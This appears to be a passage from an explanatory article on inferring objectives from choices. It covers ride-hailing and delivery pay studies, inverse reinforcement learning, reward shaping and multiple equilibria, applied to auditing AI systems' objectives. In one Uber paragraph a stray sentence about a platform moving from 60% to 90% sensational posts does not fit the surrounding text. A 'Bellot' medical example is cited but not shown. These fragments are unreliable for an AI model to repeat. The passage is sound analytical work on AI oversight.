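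| Between the levels passengers and drivers prefer | Falls | Rises | Drivers |
| Above the level drivers prefer | Falls | Falls | Neither |

Passengers might welcome an increase in a very low fare because it would shorten their waits. In the data, passenger transport fell and drivers' working hours rose, which puts Uber's fares between the levels passengers and drivers preferred. Hall and colleagues conclude that fare increases probably helped drivers and hurt passengers, even though the change in drivers' hourly earnings was too small to distinguish from zero.

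A company's choice of fare may not reveal its motive, since it might choose a fare in the middle to balance the interests of riders and drivers or only to make a profit. Hall and colleagues decline to infer Uber's incentives from their model, because a platform that benefits from growing larger may not be maximising its current profit. A fare may also reflect mistaken beliefs. According to press reports they cite, Uber's managers used spreadsheets to calculate how many more trips drivers would need after a fare cut to earn the same amount, but the calculation left out how a lower fare would change the number of people who wanted to drive or ride.

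### Can a pay rule raise earnings?

If free entry cancels out a higher fare, it may also cancel out a minimum payment for each job. Seattle introduced such a minimum for app-based delivery workers in January 2024. Companies must pay at least $5 per delivery or 44 cents a minute plus 74 cents a mile, whichever is more. *Delivering Higher Pay?* (An, Garin and Kovak, 2025) compares drivers who had mostly worked in Seattle with drivers elsewhere in Washington State, using data from Gridwise, an app that tracks work across several platforms. The data cover 2.8 million tasks by nearly 6,000 workers, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Impact of Minimum Pay Rules on Gig Delivery Drivers* (2026).

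Average base pay in Seattle rose from $5.37 to $12.52 per task. But tips fell, partly because some apps stopped customers from tipping when they ordered, and the fall cancelled out more than a third of the increase. Drivers who had been doing the most deliveries did at least 20% fewer tasks per month. After the first month, the law had no effect on their monthly earnings. They waited about five minutes longer between tasks and drove further to reach the next one. An and colleagues found no evidence that they worked fewer hours. Within three months, newcomers were doing most of Seattle's deliveries, as we would expect with free entry.

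Seattle's Office of Labor Standards reached a different conclusion. It found that pay had risen to $16 an hour, including time spent looking for jobs, and that there were more workers and more orders, according to KUOW's *Seattle says gig workers are earning more since 2022 minimum pay law*. DoorDash, a delivery company, cited another report that blamed the law for nearly a million lost orders. City officials replied that their dataset was much larger, because the law requires every delivery company to share its records.

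An and colleagues found fewer tasks in Seattle, while the city found more orders. An increase in workers would fit either account. The city's larger dataset is an advantage because Gridwise users may not be typical of all drivers and the Gridwise data end in July 2024. However, pay might have risen even without the law, which is why An and colleagues compared Seattle with the rest of the state. A similar comparison using the city's data would be the best way to resolve the disagreement.

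A change by Lyft, Uber's main US rival, seems to have had a much better result for drivers. In February 2024, Lyft guaranteed drivers at least 70% of what their passengers paid each week, after external fees, and began showing them how it divided each fare. Li, Liu and Sundararajan (2026), in *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies*, made use of Lyft introducing the change in large markets first. They analysed 47 million rides in and around Los Angeles, and estimated that the change increased drivers' working hours by 8.6% to 33.3% and their hourly earnings by 18.1% to 80.6%, depending on the method. Lyft supplied the data but did not pay for the research.

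These earnings figures don't contradict the Uber study, because they leave out idle time. Li and colleagues couldn't see when drivers were waiting for a request, so they counted working time only from when a driver accepted a trip until the passenger got out. Waiting cancelled out the gains from Uber's fare increases. The dataset also appears to record hourly earnings as zero in weeks when a driver did no trips. A driver who started working in more weeks would therefore seem to earn more per hour, even if every hour paid the same.

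Another difficulty with the comparison between drivers is that if people switched from Uber to Lyft, Lyft's drivers could do more trips without any increase in earnings across the whole market. Still, some of the gain could be real, because drivers who received the new information did a larger share of their trips at busy times and in busy places, which may have made their hours more productive. Working hours also rose by about 31% among drivers who had already been getting more than 70% every week, which suggests that they were responding to something other than the guarantee. But the effects shrank over the next 12 weeks, and data on idle time would show how much remained after drivers adjusted.

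### When objectives matter again

Free entry doesn't hold everywhere. If a city limits the number of drivers, as many have done for taxis, a higher fare can permanently raise drivers' earnings unless it drives away too many passengers. An and colleagues cite an estimate from New York in which a 10% higher price reduces ride-hailing trips by about 6.8%. Total fares would then rise by about 2.5% (1.10 × 0.932 ≈ 1.025), and with a fixed number of drivers, so would each driver's earnings. If trips fell by more than about 9%, drivers would earn less. In either case, the effect of the fare-setter's choice would be visible in drivers' earnings.

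Market power also gives objectives more influence over the outcome. Competition between drivers fixed their earnings but not Uber's fare, and in many of the cities Uber had little or no direct competition from other ride-hailing companies. A change in competition can therefore reveal an existing objective. If the constrained platform's rivals closed, it could move from 60% sensational posts towards the 90% that best serves its system's objective, and the feed would start to reflect that objective.

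Even with free entry, adjustment takes time. Hall and colleagues compare their results with a 2003 study by Chang-Tai Hsieh and Enrico Moretti, which found that higher house prices did not raise estate agents' earnings over ten years. Agents receive a percentage of the sale price, but there also, newcomers took a share of the business. Uber drivers needed only about eight weeks to adjust, because they can change their hours from day to day. Delivery drivers in Seattle earned roughly $175 more in the month when the pay rule began, so an analyst with data only through January 2024 would have judged the rule a success.

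## Can a single agent's objective be recovered from its choices?

Rivals, customers and drivers make it harder to infer an objective from a market, but the problem remains without them. Even if a single AI system makes the same kind of decision repeatedly in an unchanging environment, and an analyst can record its choices for as long as they like, many different objectives will fit the data equally well.

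Suppose a system picks posts for a single user, who is either calm or agitated. A sensational post leaves the user agitated at the time of the next choice, and an ordinary post leaves them calm. An analyst finds that the system picks a sensational post 71% of the time, whatever the user's mood. A post objective, which gives the system a reward of 0.9 for each sensational post and nothing for an ordinary one, could produce this behavior. So could a mood objective, which gives a reward of 1 whenever the user is agitated at the time of a choice, regardless of the post. A regulator would probably worry more about a system rewarded for its user's agitation than about one rewarded for showing sensational posts.

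To see why the data can't separate these two objectives, we need a model of how rewards lead to choices. Economists and computer scientists developed nearly the same one. Economists use dynamic discrete choice models to study people who repeatedly pick among a few options while weighing future consequences, such as workers choosing between jobs. Computer scientists use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from behaviour, such as the choices of expert drivers.

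### From rewards to choices

In both fields, an agent in state s takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). In the feed, the state is the user's mood and the action is the post. The discount factor β is the weight the agent puts on next period's payoff relative to this period's, and we can set it to 0.9 for the feed. The value V(s) of a state is the most the agent can expect to get from there onwards. It satisfies Bellman's equation:

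V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + β E[V(s′) | s, a] }.

An agent that follows this equation takes the same action every time it is in the same state, unless two actions are exactly tied. Real choices vary more than that. The economist John Rust, in a 1987 study of when to replace bus engines, assumed that the agent also sees a small extra payoff for each action, which changes every period and which the analyst never sees. If these shocks are independent, have an average of zero and follow a standard bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the model reduces to three formulas:

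Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[V(s′) | s, a]

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summing over the actions

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b), summing over all actions b

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a, apart from its current shock, V(s) is now an average over the shocks, and π(a | s) is the probability that the analyst sees action a. The last formula is known as the logit, or softmax. It implies that the log-odds between two actions equal the difference in their Q values:

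log [π(a | s) / π(b | s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b).

A split of 71% to 29% means log-odds of 0.9. Under the post objective, the user's mood never affects reward, so both moods have the same value and the two posts differ only in immediate reward, by 0.9. Under the mood objective, both posts bring the same reward now, but a sensational post makes the user agitated next period. That is worth 1 next period, or 0.9 after discounting, so the log-odds are the same as under the post objective.

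A common version of inverse reinforcement learning has no hidden shocks. Instead, the agent chooses its own probabilities q and receives a bonus for unpredictability, measured by the entropy −Σ q(a) log q(a). In each state it maximises

Σ q(a) Q(s, a) − Σ q(a) log q(a).

Since the probabilities must sum to one, Q(s, a) − log q(a) must be the same for every action at the maximum. This makes q(a) proportional to exp Q(s, a), which is the logit formula again, and the maximum value is log Σ exp Q(s, a). Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models imply the same probabilities for every sequence of states and actions. The models are therefore themselves observationally equivalent, and an analyst can't tell whether the system shows ordinary posts 29% of the time because of factors only it can see or because it values variety.

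The agent's choices also don't reveal the absolute strength of its preferences, because an agent with rewards and random shocks twice as large would make the same choices. Researchers usually fix the size of the shocks and measure rewards relative to it, as van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) explain in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*.

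### Rewards that leave no trace

Choose any function h that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + h(s) − β E[h(s′) | s, a].

This change is called reward shaping. To show that it leaves every choice probability the same, suppose that it raises each Q(s, a) by h(s). Every term in the sum for V(s) is then multiplied by exp h(s), so V(s) also rises by h(s). Substituting the new reward and the new values into the formula for Q gives

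r(s, a) + h(s) − β E[h(s′) | s, a] + β E[V(s′) + h(s′) | s, a] = Q(s, a) + h(s).

The two terms in h(s′) cancel, so the guess solves the equations. Because β is below 1, it is the only solution. In each state, all the Q values have risen by the same amount, so the differences between them, and therefore the probabilities, are unchanged.

In the feed, setting h to 1 for an agitated user and 0 for a calm one turns the post objective into the mood objective. For example, the reward for showing a sensational post becomes 0.9 + 0 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 if the user is calm and 0.9 + 1 − 0.9 × 1 = 1 if the user is agitated.

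Shaping accounts for all the ambiguity in the reward if the analyst knows the discount factor, the dynamics and the distribution of the shocks. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved this for dynamic discrete choice in 2002, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved it for the entropy version in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). For any values the analyst assigns to the states, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed choices. Counting gives the same answer for the feed. Its two states and two actions make four unknown rewards, but the data contain only two independent probabilities, one for each state, so two numbers remain free, again one for each state.

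If the analyst sets all these values to zero, the reward function becomes

r̂(s, a) = log π(a | s).

The probabilities in each state sum to one, so V(s) = log 1 = 0 everywhere, and the agent appears to pick each action for its immediate reward alone. This works whenever every action has some chance of being chosen. Suppose a shopping app gives away free delivery for a year to get customers into the habit of using it. Under this reward function, its system appears to give away free delivery for the immediate reward of doing so, not to build the habit. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) calls this a "trivial estimator" that fits perfectly but differs from the true reward. Cao and colleagues note that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted agent.

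The discount factor isn't identified either. Suppose a system can take a payoff now or wait for a payoff of 8 next period, and the log-odds of taking the payoff now are 1, or about 73%. If u is the immediate payoff,

u − 8β = 1.

A discount factor of 0.9 fits if the immediate payoff is 8.2, since 8.2 − 7.2 = 1. A discount factor of 0.5 fits if the immediate payoff is 5, since 5 − 4 = 1. Rust showed in 1994 that choices alone do not reveal the discount factor. Magnac and Thesmar showed the stronger result that for every discount factor of at least 0 and below 1, some reward function explains the choices perfectly. An analyst therefore can't tell whether a system is patient or impatient by watching it make more choices.

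### What would pin it down?

The usual remedy in economics is to fix the reward of one action in every state, often at zero. Kang sets out how this works. If action a₀ has a reward of zero, the formulas for Q and π combine into

V(s) = β E[V(s′) | s, a₀] − log π(a₀ | s).

Everything here except V is known or observable, so the analyst can solve for V and then work back to the other rewards. In the feed example, if the analyst assumes that ordinary posts bring no reward, then both moods have a value of 12.4 and a sensational post has a reward of 0.9. The analyst therefore recovers the post objective, even if the system really has the mood objective.

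Machine learning researchers sometimes assume instead that the reward depends only on the state. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning relies on this assumption, and Kang shows that the method also needs predictable dynamics, suitably connected states and training that fully succeeds. For the feed, assuming a state-only reward rules out any reward for posts as such and leaves the mood objective. Two standard, seemingly reasonable assumptions therefore lead to opposite conclusions from the same data.

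Kang describes fixing one action's reward as a normalisation, not a restriction, because the model can still fit any pattern of choices. Rawat and Rust call the same step "far from innocuous" because a wrong value can lead to wrong predictions. Both descriptions are accurate, but Rawat and Rust's matters more for recovering the objective. Assuming a value is safest when there is outside evidence for it, such as when the action is leaving the market and receiving nothing afterwards. It's less clear that an AI system gets the same reward from doing nothing in every situation.

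Economists identify the discount factor by looking for something that changes future payoffs without changing the immediate payoff. In the example above, suppose the later payoff rises from 8 to 9. A system with a discount factor of 0.9 then has log-odds of 0.1 for taking the payoff now, and a system with a discount factor of 0.5 has log-odds of 0.5. The analyst can infer the discount factor from the size of the drop in log-odds, as long as the immediate payoff stays the same, a condition called an exclusion restriction.

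*Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019) describes a study of drivers who collect loyalty points when they buy gasoline. The points presumably don't affect how useful a tank of gasoline is today, so if drivers buy more often as they get closer to a reward, they must care about the future. Economists had generally thought that this kind of assumption, called an exclusion restriction, would reveal the exact discount factor. Abbring and Daljord prove that it usually leaves a list of possible values, which is finite once values very close to 1 are excluded. In one of their examples, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both fit the same choices, because the agent could be impatient and face large differences in future value, or be patient and face small ones. The answer is unique in some simpler problems, such as choosing when to stop or start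 afresh. An exclusion restriction also makes the model testable, since no data on choices could contradict the model without one.

*Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2026) instead uses assumptions about the shape of the reward, for example that a farmer's payoff from a crop rises with its market profitability, and doesn't need to fix the reward of any action. The paper studies crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. For a group of farmers who planted corn after corn about 40% of the time, this one assumption puts the discount factor between 0.681 and 0.848. Most studies assume a value between 0.9 and 0.99, which would make these farmers look more patient than they are. But economic theory provides much more information about a farmer's profits than about the shape of an AI system's reward, so the same kind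 of assumption is harder to justify for AI.

The most promising approach for AI systems is to observe the same agent in a second environment. Suppose the platform adds a pause between posts, so users calm down before the next choice whatever they have just seen. A system with the post objective still picks sensational posts 71% of the time, while one with the mood objective has no reason to prefer either post and picks each half the time. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments with different dynamics or discount factors are enough to recover the reward, up to a constant, if the environments differ in the right way.

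The 2022 paper *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* explains that two reward functions remain indistinguishable if shaping can turn one into the other in both environments. Suppose the discount factor is 0.45 in the original feed and 0.9 in the second environment, but a sensational post in the second environment agitates the user only half the time instead of every time. The two changes cancel out because 0.45 × 1 = 0.9 × 0.5, so a post objective and a mood objective that matched in the first environment also match in the second. With limited data, environments that are merely similar are also a problem, because small errors in the estimated probabilities become large errors in the reward.

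### Predictions that survive a wrong reward

An analyst may not need to know an agent's true reward function to predict what it will do next. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows that some predictions about new situations, called identified counterfactuals, are the same for every reward function that fits the data. In both of the paper's applications, firms entering a market and farmers choosing how to use land, only some counterfactuals are identified.

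If a new rule adds a known amount to the reward for some action, it adds the same amount to the true reward and to any shaped version of it. By the shaping formula, the two still differ only by h(s) − β E[h(s′) | s, a], so they imply the same choices. The same is true if the rule removes an option without changing the dynamics of the others. But if the rule changes the dynamics, the expected value of h(s′) changes too, and the shaping terms may no longer cancel. Changing rewards in proportion can also make the two imply different choices, because the size of the change then depends on which reward function is correct.

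The table applies this to the feed, assuming that the system knows about each change and adapts to it.

| Change | Sensational posts under the post objective | Sensational posts under the mood objective |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 71% |
| A fine of 0.9 for each sensational post | 50% | 50% |
| Users calm down between posts | 71% | 50% |
| The total reward in any period with a sensational post is halved | 61% | 65% for a calm user, 53% for an agitated one |

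A regulator could therefore predict the effect of the fine without knowing the system's objective, but would need to know it to predict the effect of the pause between posts. An analyst who wrongly assumed that ordinary posts bring no reward would expect the pause to achieve nothing.

Some facts about how well the agent is doing can also be recovered. Van der Laan and colleagues show that if the discount factor is known, the log of the choice probabilities is enough to calculate how much better one policy is than another by the agent's own standards. Over a whole sequence of choices, the shaping terms cancel in pairs, leaving only h of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. In the feed, always showing sensational posts is worth 9 more than always showing ordinary ones under either objective.

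This helps explain why inverse reinforcement learning can be useful even when it doesn't find the true reward. Rawat and Rust describe how Google estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved its route recommendations by 16% to 24% on a measure of overall quality. A shaped version of the true preferences would give the same recommendations as long as the roads behave as before. But Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues find in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that only a narrow set of counterfactuals has a unique answer like this, and they look for bounds on the rest.

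### What if the agent makes mistakes?

So far, we have assumed that the agent pursues its objective well, apart from some randomness. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's biases and limitations. An analyst who sees only the behaviour has to infer both R and p.

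Any reward function is then possible, because the planner might ignore it and still produce the observed behaviour. The agent could also be perfectly maximising a reward for doing exactly what it does, or perfectly minimising the opposite reward. More generally, if a planner and a reward function explain the behaviour, so do the negative of that reward function and a planner that treats each reward function as the first planner would treat its negative. A system that shows mostly sensational posts may be trying to agitate users and succeeding, or trying to calm them and consistently choosing the wrong posts. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help, because both explanations can match its behaviour in all of them.

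Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't reliably recover the true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the true planner on the true reward function produces the agent's behaviour, so a program for the behaviour needs to be only slightly longer than a program for the true pair. A few more instructions turn that program into one of the degenerate explanations above, such as a planner that ignores its reward, so the degenerate explanation is never much more complex than the true one. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also takes only a few instructions, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish a reward function from its opposite.

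They also argue that a sensible account of a human being would be considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify every bias precisely, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture supported by examples.

One objection is that the same argument would apply to physics, where simplicity seems to work well. Physicists divide the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, and someone could construct degenerate divisions there too, for example by putting the whole history into the laws. The shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour might also run a sensible planner on a sensible reward function, so it would contain the right parts even if the degenerate explanation mislabels them. This is possible, but it goes against Armstrong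 and Mindermann's conjecture, and nobody has such a program to inspect. The comparison with physics is also limited, because someone who wants to give people what they want has to know which part is the reward function, while a physicist may not care which of two divisions is correct if both predict the same events.

Another reply is that people may not have a reward function in their heads, so there may be no true division to find. That would make the result less surprising, but it wouldn't help anyone infer preferences.

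Armstrong and Mindermann think it may still be possible to infer an agent's objective. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and a few of them might be enough to infer the rest.

With an AI system, some of the evidence about the planner can come from behavior other than the choices being explained. If developers instruct the feed's system to keep users calm and it does so easily, it is hard to believe that this was already its objective and it kept picking the wrong posts. This inference assumes that the system uses the same abilities whether or not it is following instructions, which is a much weaker assumption than perfect rationality.

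### From model agents to trained models

Developers can collect data that economists cannot. They can put a trained model in the same situation thousands of times, often read its choice probabilities directly, and build as many simulated environments as their resources allow. An outside analyst who sees only the posts in a feed can do none of this. But the logit formula isn't necessarily true of a model that calculates its choice probabilities with a softmax. The trivial reward shows that any set of positive probabilities can be written in that form, even if the numbers inside it have nothing to do with future rewards. A developer who knows the discount factor used in training also doesn't necessarily know how patient the resulting model is.

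The model's beliefs are a more serious problem. In the formulas, p(s′ | s, a) is what the agent expects to happen, but analysts normally estimate it from what actually happens. This assumes the agent's expectations are accurate, which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption even for people. The assumption can fail badly for a model trained on old data or in a simulator, and Bellot and colleagues' medical AI example showed that a different belief can reverse a choice while the objective stays the same. Researchers can sometimes infer beliefs if they know the reward. For example, Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players, who presumably want to win. It inferred from their serves how they thought each direction affected their chances of winning. Analysts can't do this for an AI system whose objective is in question, because they don't know its reward.

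Mistaken beliefs can also make the two-environment experiment misleading. Suppose the feed's system has the mood objective, and the platform introduces the pause that lets users calm down. If nobody retrains the system and nothing in its input reveals the change, it will still expect sensational posts to agitate people and will keep choosing them 71% of the time. An analyst who assumes the system understands the new environment will conclude that it has the post objective. To avoid this error, the analyst would need to check what the system expects to happen after each post, for example by having it predict the user's next mood. Even a correct prediction would help only if the system uses the same expectations when it chooses posts. In a market, the analyst would also need to check how the system expects rivals to react.

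## What changes when agents respond to one another?

In a market, a system's payoff depends on what its rivals do, and they respond to what it does. This creates two obstacles to inferring its objective that don't arise with a single agent. The system's choices reveal only an average of its payoffs over its rivals' behaviour, and the same payoffs can lead to several different outcomes.

### What an average hides

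Suppose that two delivery companies, A and B, use AI systems to decide whether to open in each new town. They decide at the same time, and B opens in half of the towns. A's system gets 0 for staying out, and its objective could be any of these:

| A's objective | Payoff if B stays out | Payoff if B opens | Average if B opens 50% of the time | Average if B opens 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
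| Avoid B | 10 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Ignore B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fight B | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2 |

As long as B opens half the time, opening has an expected payoff of 5 under all three objectives, so A's system behaves the same way under each. Checking afterwards where B opened doesn't help an analyst tell the objectives apart, because A's system chose without knowing. A competition regulator would be much more worried about a system that opens in order to fight its rival than about one with either of the other two objectives.

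The two objectives lead A's system to act differently if B changes its behaviour. For example, a tax that only B pays might cut B's openings to 20% of towns. A's system would then open more often if its objective is to avoid B and less often if its objective is to fight B. This test requires that the tax affect A's payoff only through B's behaviour (an exclusion restriction) and that A's system detect the change in B's behaviour.

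Watching a market for longer does not make up for a lack of change in it. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds, such as rangers who patrol a park and poachers who choose where to hunt. If the rangers never change their patrols, the poachers' choices reveal only their average reward against those patrols. The paper proves that in some games, no amount of such data is enough to choose a good new policy reliably. Its solution is for the leader to vary its policy, choosing policies that will be informative about the follower's reward. The leader's loss from not knowing the reward then roughly halves each time the number of observations quadruples. A regulator can rarely experiment on a company's rivals in this way, though the company itself might be able to.

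### The same payoffs, different outcomes

Now suppose both companies care only about profit. A company that opens alone earns 5, but if both open, each loses 2. If B opens, A earns more by staying out, and if B stays out, A earns more by opening. The same is true for B, so in one equilibrium only A opens, and in another only B does. In a third equilibrium, each opens with probability 5/7. The expected profit from opening is then 5 × 2/7 − 2 × 5/7 = 0, the same as from staying out. In this equilibrium, both companies open and lose money in about half of the towns.

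If company A serves one town and company B serves another, the two towns may still have exactly the same payoffs. History, or each company's expectations about the other, might explain why different companies serve them.

To estimate payoffs, econometricians normally start from the likelihood, which is the probability a model assigns to the observed data. The entry game doesn't have a unique one. To see why, leave aside the equilibrium with random choices and let profits vary between towns for reasons the analyst can't see. For each company independently, suppose there is a 10% chance that it would lose money even alone, a 10% chance that it would make money even alongside its rival, and an 80% chance that it would make money only if alone. The model then predicts:

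- Both companies open in 1% of towns, and neither opens in another 1%.
- Only A can open in 17% of towns. In 9%, A would make money in any case and B needs to be alone or can't make money at all. In the other 8%, A would make money alone and B wouldn't.
- Only B can open in another 17%, for the same reasons.
- Either company could be the one that opens in the remaining 64%.

The probability that A opens alone could be anything from 17% to 81%. Adding the highest probability the model allows for each outcome gives 1% + 1% + 81% + 81% = 164%. Ciliberto and Tamer (2009), in *Market Structure and Multiple Equilibria in Airline Markets*, describe this problem for the entry game that Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss made standard in the early 1990s. Tamer (2003), in *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria*, calls such a model incomplete rather than incoherent,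 because it contains no contradiction but doesn't always determine which outcome occurs.

An equilibrium selection rule supplies the missing part by specifying how often each equilibrium occurs when several are possible. If each company opens in half of the undecided towns, A opens alone in 17% + 32% = 49% of towns, and the likelihood is unique. But the answer then depends on the rule. The following two structures predict the same outcomes:

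| | Identical companies | A has higher profits |
|---|---|---|
| A would lose money even alone | 10% | 5% |
| A would make money even alongside B | 10% | 20% |
| B would lose money even alone | 10% | 20% |
| B would make money even alongside A | 10% | 5% |
| A opens when either company could | 70.5% | 50% |
| **Predicted: only A opens** | 62% | 62% |
| **Predicted: only B opens** | 36% | 36% |
| **Predicted: both open** | 1% | 1% |
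| **Predicted: neither opens** | 1% | 1% |

If the companies are otherwise identical but A usually enters the undecided towns first, an analyst who assumes that those towns split evenly will wrongly conclude that A is more profitable or that its system gives more weight to expansion.

Bresnahan and Reiss avoided choosing a rule by modelling the number of companies that open, not which ones. Each undecided town gets exactly one company in both equilibria, so the number has a unique likelihood. In this example, however, the predicted numbers are also the same in both columns, so further data would be needed to distinguish the columns. Counting also fails if rivals differ so much that the number of companies varies between equilibria. Ciliberto and Tamer point out that a market might have room for either one large firm or two small ones.

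Jovanovic (1989), in *Observable Implications of Models with Multiple Equilibria*, gave an example in which counting is no use at all, and de Paula (2012), in *Econometric Analysis of Games with Multiple Equilibria*, explains it as a version of the entry game. Suppose two companies decide whether to adopt a technology. Each has a cost drawn at random between 0 and 1, and adopting brings a benefit Δ below 1, but only if both adopt. It is always an equilibrium for neither to adopt. It is also an equilibrium for both to adopt if both costs are below Δ, which happens with probability Δ². If they choose this equilibrium a share λ of the time when it is available, then

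P(both adopt) = λΔ².

If both companies adopt in 16% of markets, the benefit could be 0.4 if they always adopt when they can, or 0.8 if they do so a quarter of the time. The data are consistent with any benefit from 0.4 to 1.

### Can the selection rule be estimated?

One way around the problem is to find markets in which one company's choice is certain. The other company then effectively faces a single-agent decision, and its choices reveal its payoffs. Tamer proved that this can identify the payoffs in the entry game if some variable affects only one company's profit and takes sufficiently extreme values. *Identification and Estimation of a Discrete Game of Complete Information* (Bajari, Hong and Ryan, 2010) uses similar conditions and also estimates the selection rule. De Paula gives a real example that nearly meets these conditions. Ciliberto and Tamer found that longer distances strongly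 reduce Southwest Airlines' profits but slightly raise those of traditional carriers. Southwest will probably stay out of very long routes, so the traditional carriers' decisions there are better evidence of their own profits. But extreme cases are rare, and estimates that rely on them improve slowly as data accumulate.

Even a correctly estimated rule may no longer hold after a change in policy. De Paula quotes the game theorist Roger Myerson's argument that anything that draws players' attention to one equilibrium can make them expect it, and so bring it about. A regulator's announcement could do this, and presumably so could replacing human decision-makers with AI systems that have the same objective.

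Multiple equilibria sometimes make payoffs easier to identify, because they add variation to the data. If B is cautious in some towns and aggressive in others only because the towns are in different equilibria, the analyst sees how A responds to both, which is needed to solve the averaging problem. But the analyst has to know that A's payoffs are the same in all these towns and which equilibrium each town is in.

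### What repetition adds

Repeated play allows many more outcomes than a single round. Suppose companies A and B each decide every month whether to operate in the same town. Both want only profit and have a discount factor of 0.9. They could take turns, because one company operating alone is an equilibrium in any single month.

They could also follow a four-month cycle in which A operates, then nobody, then B, then nobody. Nobody operating isn't an equilibrium in a single month, since either company could open and earn 5. But suppose that if one of them does, the other operates every month from then on. The company that broke the pattern would earn nothing more, because it would rather stay out than lose 2. Following the pattern is worth more than the immediate 5, even to the company that must wait three months for its next turn:

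5 × 0.9³ / (1 − 0.9⁴) ≈ 10.6.

The systems have the same objective in a town that misses deliveries every other month as in a town that gets them every month. An analyst who saw the first town might conclude instead that demand was weak or that the systems disliked opening. The alternating pattern works only if the discount factor is at least about 0.82, which would rule it out for impatient systems, but choices alone don't reveal the discount factor.

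Game theorists call general results like this folk theorems. Roughly, when players are patient enough, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Here, a company can always get 0 by staying out, so neither company can lose money overall in equilibrium. The same objective can still lead to a wide range of outcomes.

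### How much variation is enough?

Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, calculate what must vary for an analyst to infer a firm's payoffs from its choices. They assume that the analyst knows the discount factor and the distribution of the random shocks, that the firm's payoffs stay the same, and that each firm's choices depend only on the current state. The last assumption excludes strategies like the four-month cycle unless the state includes enough of the past.

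Changes in the dynamics and changes in a rival's policy both help distinguish between possible rewards. A change in the dynamics alters how actions affect future states, and distinguishes rewards that differ only by reward shaping. New rival policies can't distinguish all such rewards if the dynamics stay the same and payoffs are unrestricted, because the shaping terms cancel however the rival behaves. A change in the rival's policy alters the average over the rival's actions, which no change in the dynamics can do.

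To see why, suppose that towns are either quiet or busy and that A's system gets an extra reward that depends only on the town and on whether B is there. The table shows this reward and its average under three policies B might follow. The probability that B is there is in brackets.

| Town | B absent | B present | Average, policy 1 | Average, policy 2 | Average, policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
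| Quiet | 0 | 5 | 1 (20%) | 3 (60%) | 2.5 (50%) |
| Busy | −3 | 7 | 1 (40%) | 3 (60%) | 2 (50%) |

Under policy 1 or policy 2, the extra reward averages the same in quiet and busy towns. A's system can't gain more of it by steering a town towards either state, so the reward doesn't affect its choices, however towns change over time. Under policy 3, a quiet town is worth more to the system, so its choices can begin to reveal the reward.

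With M states and B possible combinations of rivals' actions, unrestricted payoffs can be identified only with at least two sets of dynamics and at least

(MB − 1) / (M − 1)

rival policies, rounded up. The smallest example has two states, two actions for the firm and two for its rival, and therefore eight payoffs. Adding a constant to all eight never affects choices, which leaves seven numbers to find. The formula gives (4 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 3 policies. In Liu and Lin's example, three policies under one set of dynamics supply only six independent equations, and a shaping term remains free. Observing the same three policies under a second set of dynamics supplies the seventh.

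The number of policies the analyst needs grows quickly with the number of rivals. Five rivals that can each be active or inactive produce 32 combinations, so the analyst needs at least 33 policies. If each rival has its own effect on profit, seven policies are enough, provided there are at least six states. If every active rival changes profit by the same amount, three are enough. With restrictions like these, one set of dynamics can also be enough, although the analyst may need more policies.

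These counts treat policies as distinct even when they differ only slightly. A rival that enters 50%, 50.1% and 50.2% of the time has three policies. If B's probability of opening rises from 50% to 50.1%, the expected payoff for a system that wants to avoid B falls only from 5 to 4.99, while the payoff for a system that ignores B stays at 5. Telling the two systems apart would take a very large amount of data.

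Liu and Lin show that when rivals' behaviour varies a tenth as much, measuring an effect that depends on one rival takes roughly 100 times as much data, and measuring one that depends on two rivals jointly takes roughly 10,000 times as much. The joint effect is harder to measure because rivals' private shocks are independent, so it shows up only through the product of two small changes. More variation in the dynamics can't make up for this. In simulations with 2,000 markets, they reduced their measure of variation in the rival's behaviour from 0.4 to 0.02. The interval around a payoff that depended on the rival widened from 0.3 to 8.8, while the interval around one that didn't stayed at about 0.11.

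### American and Southwest

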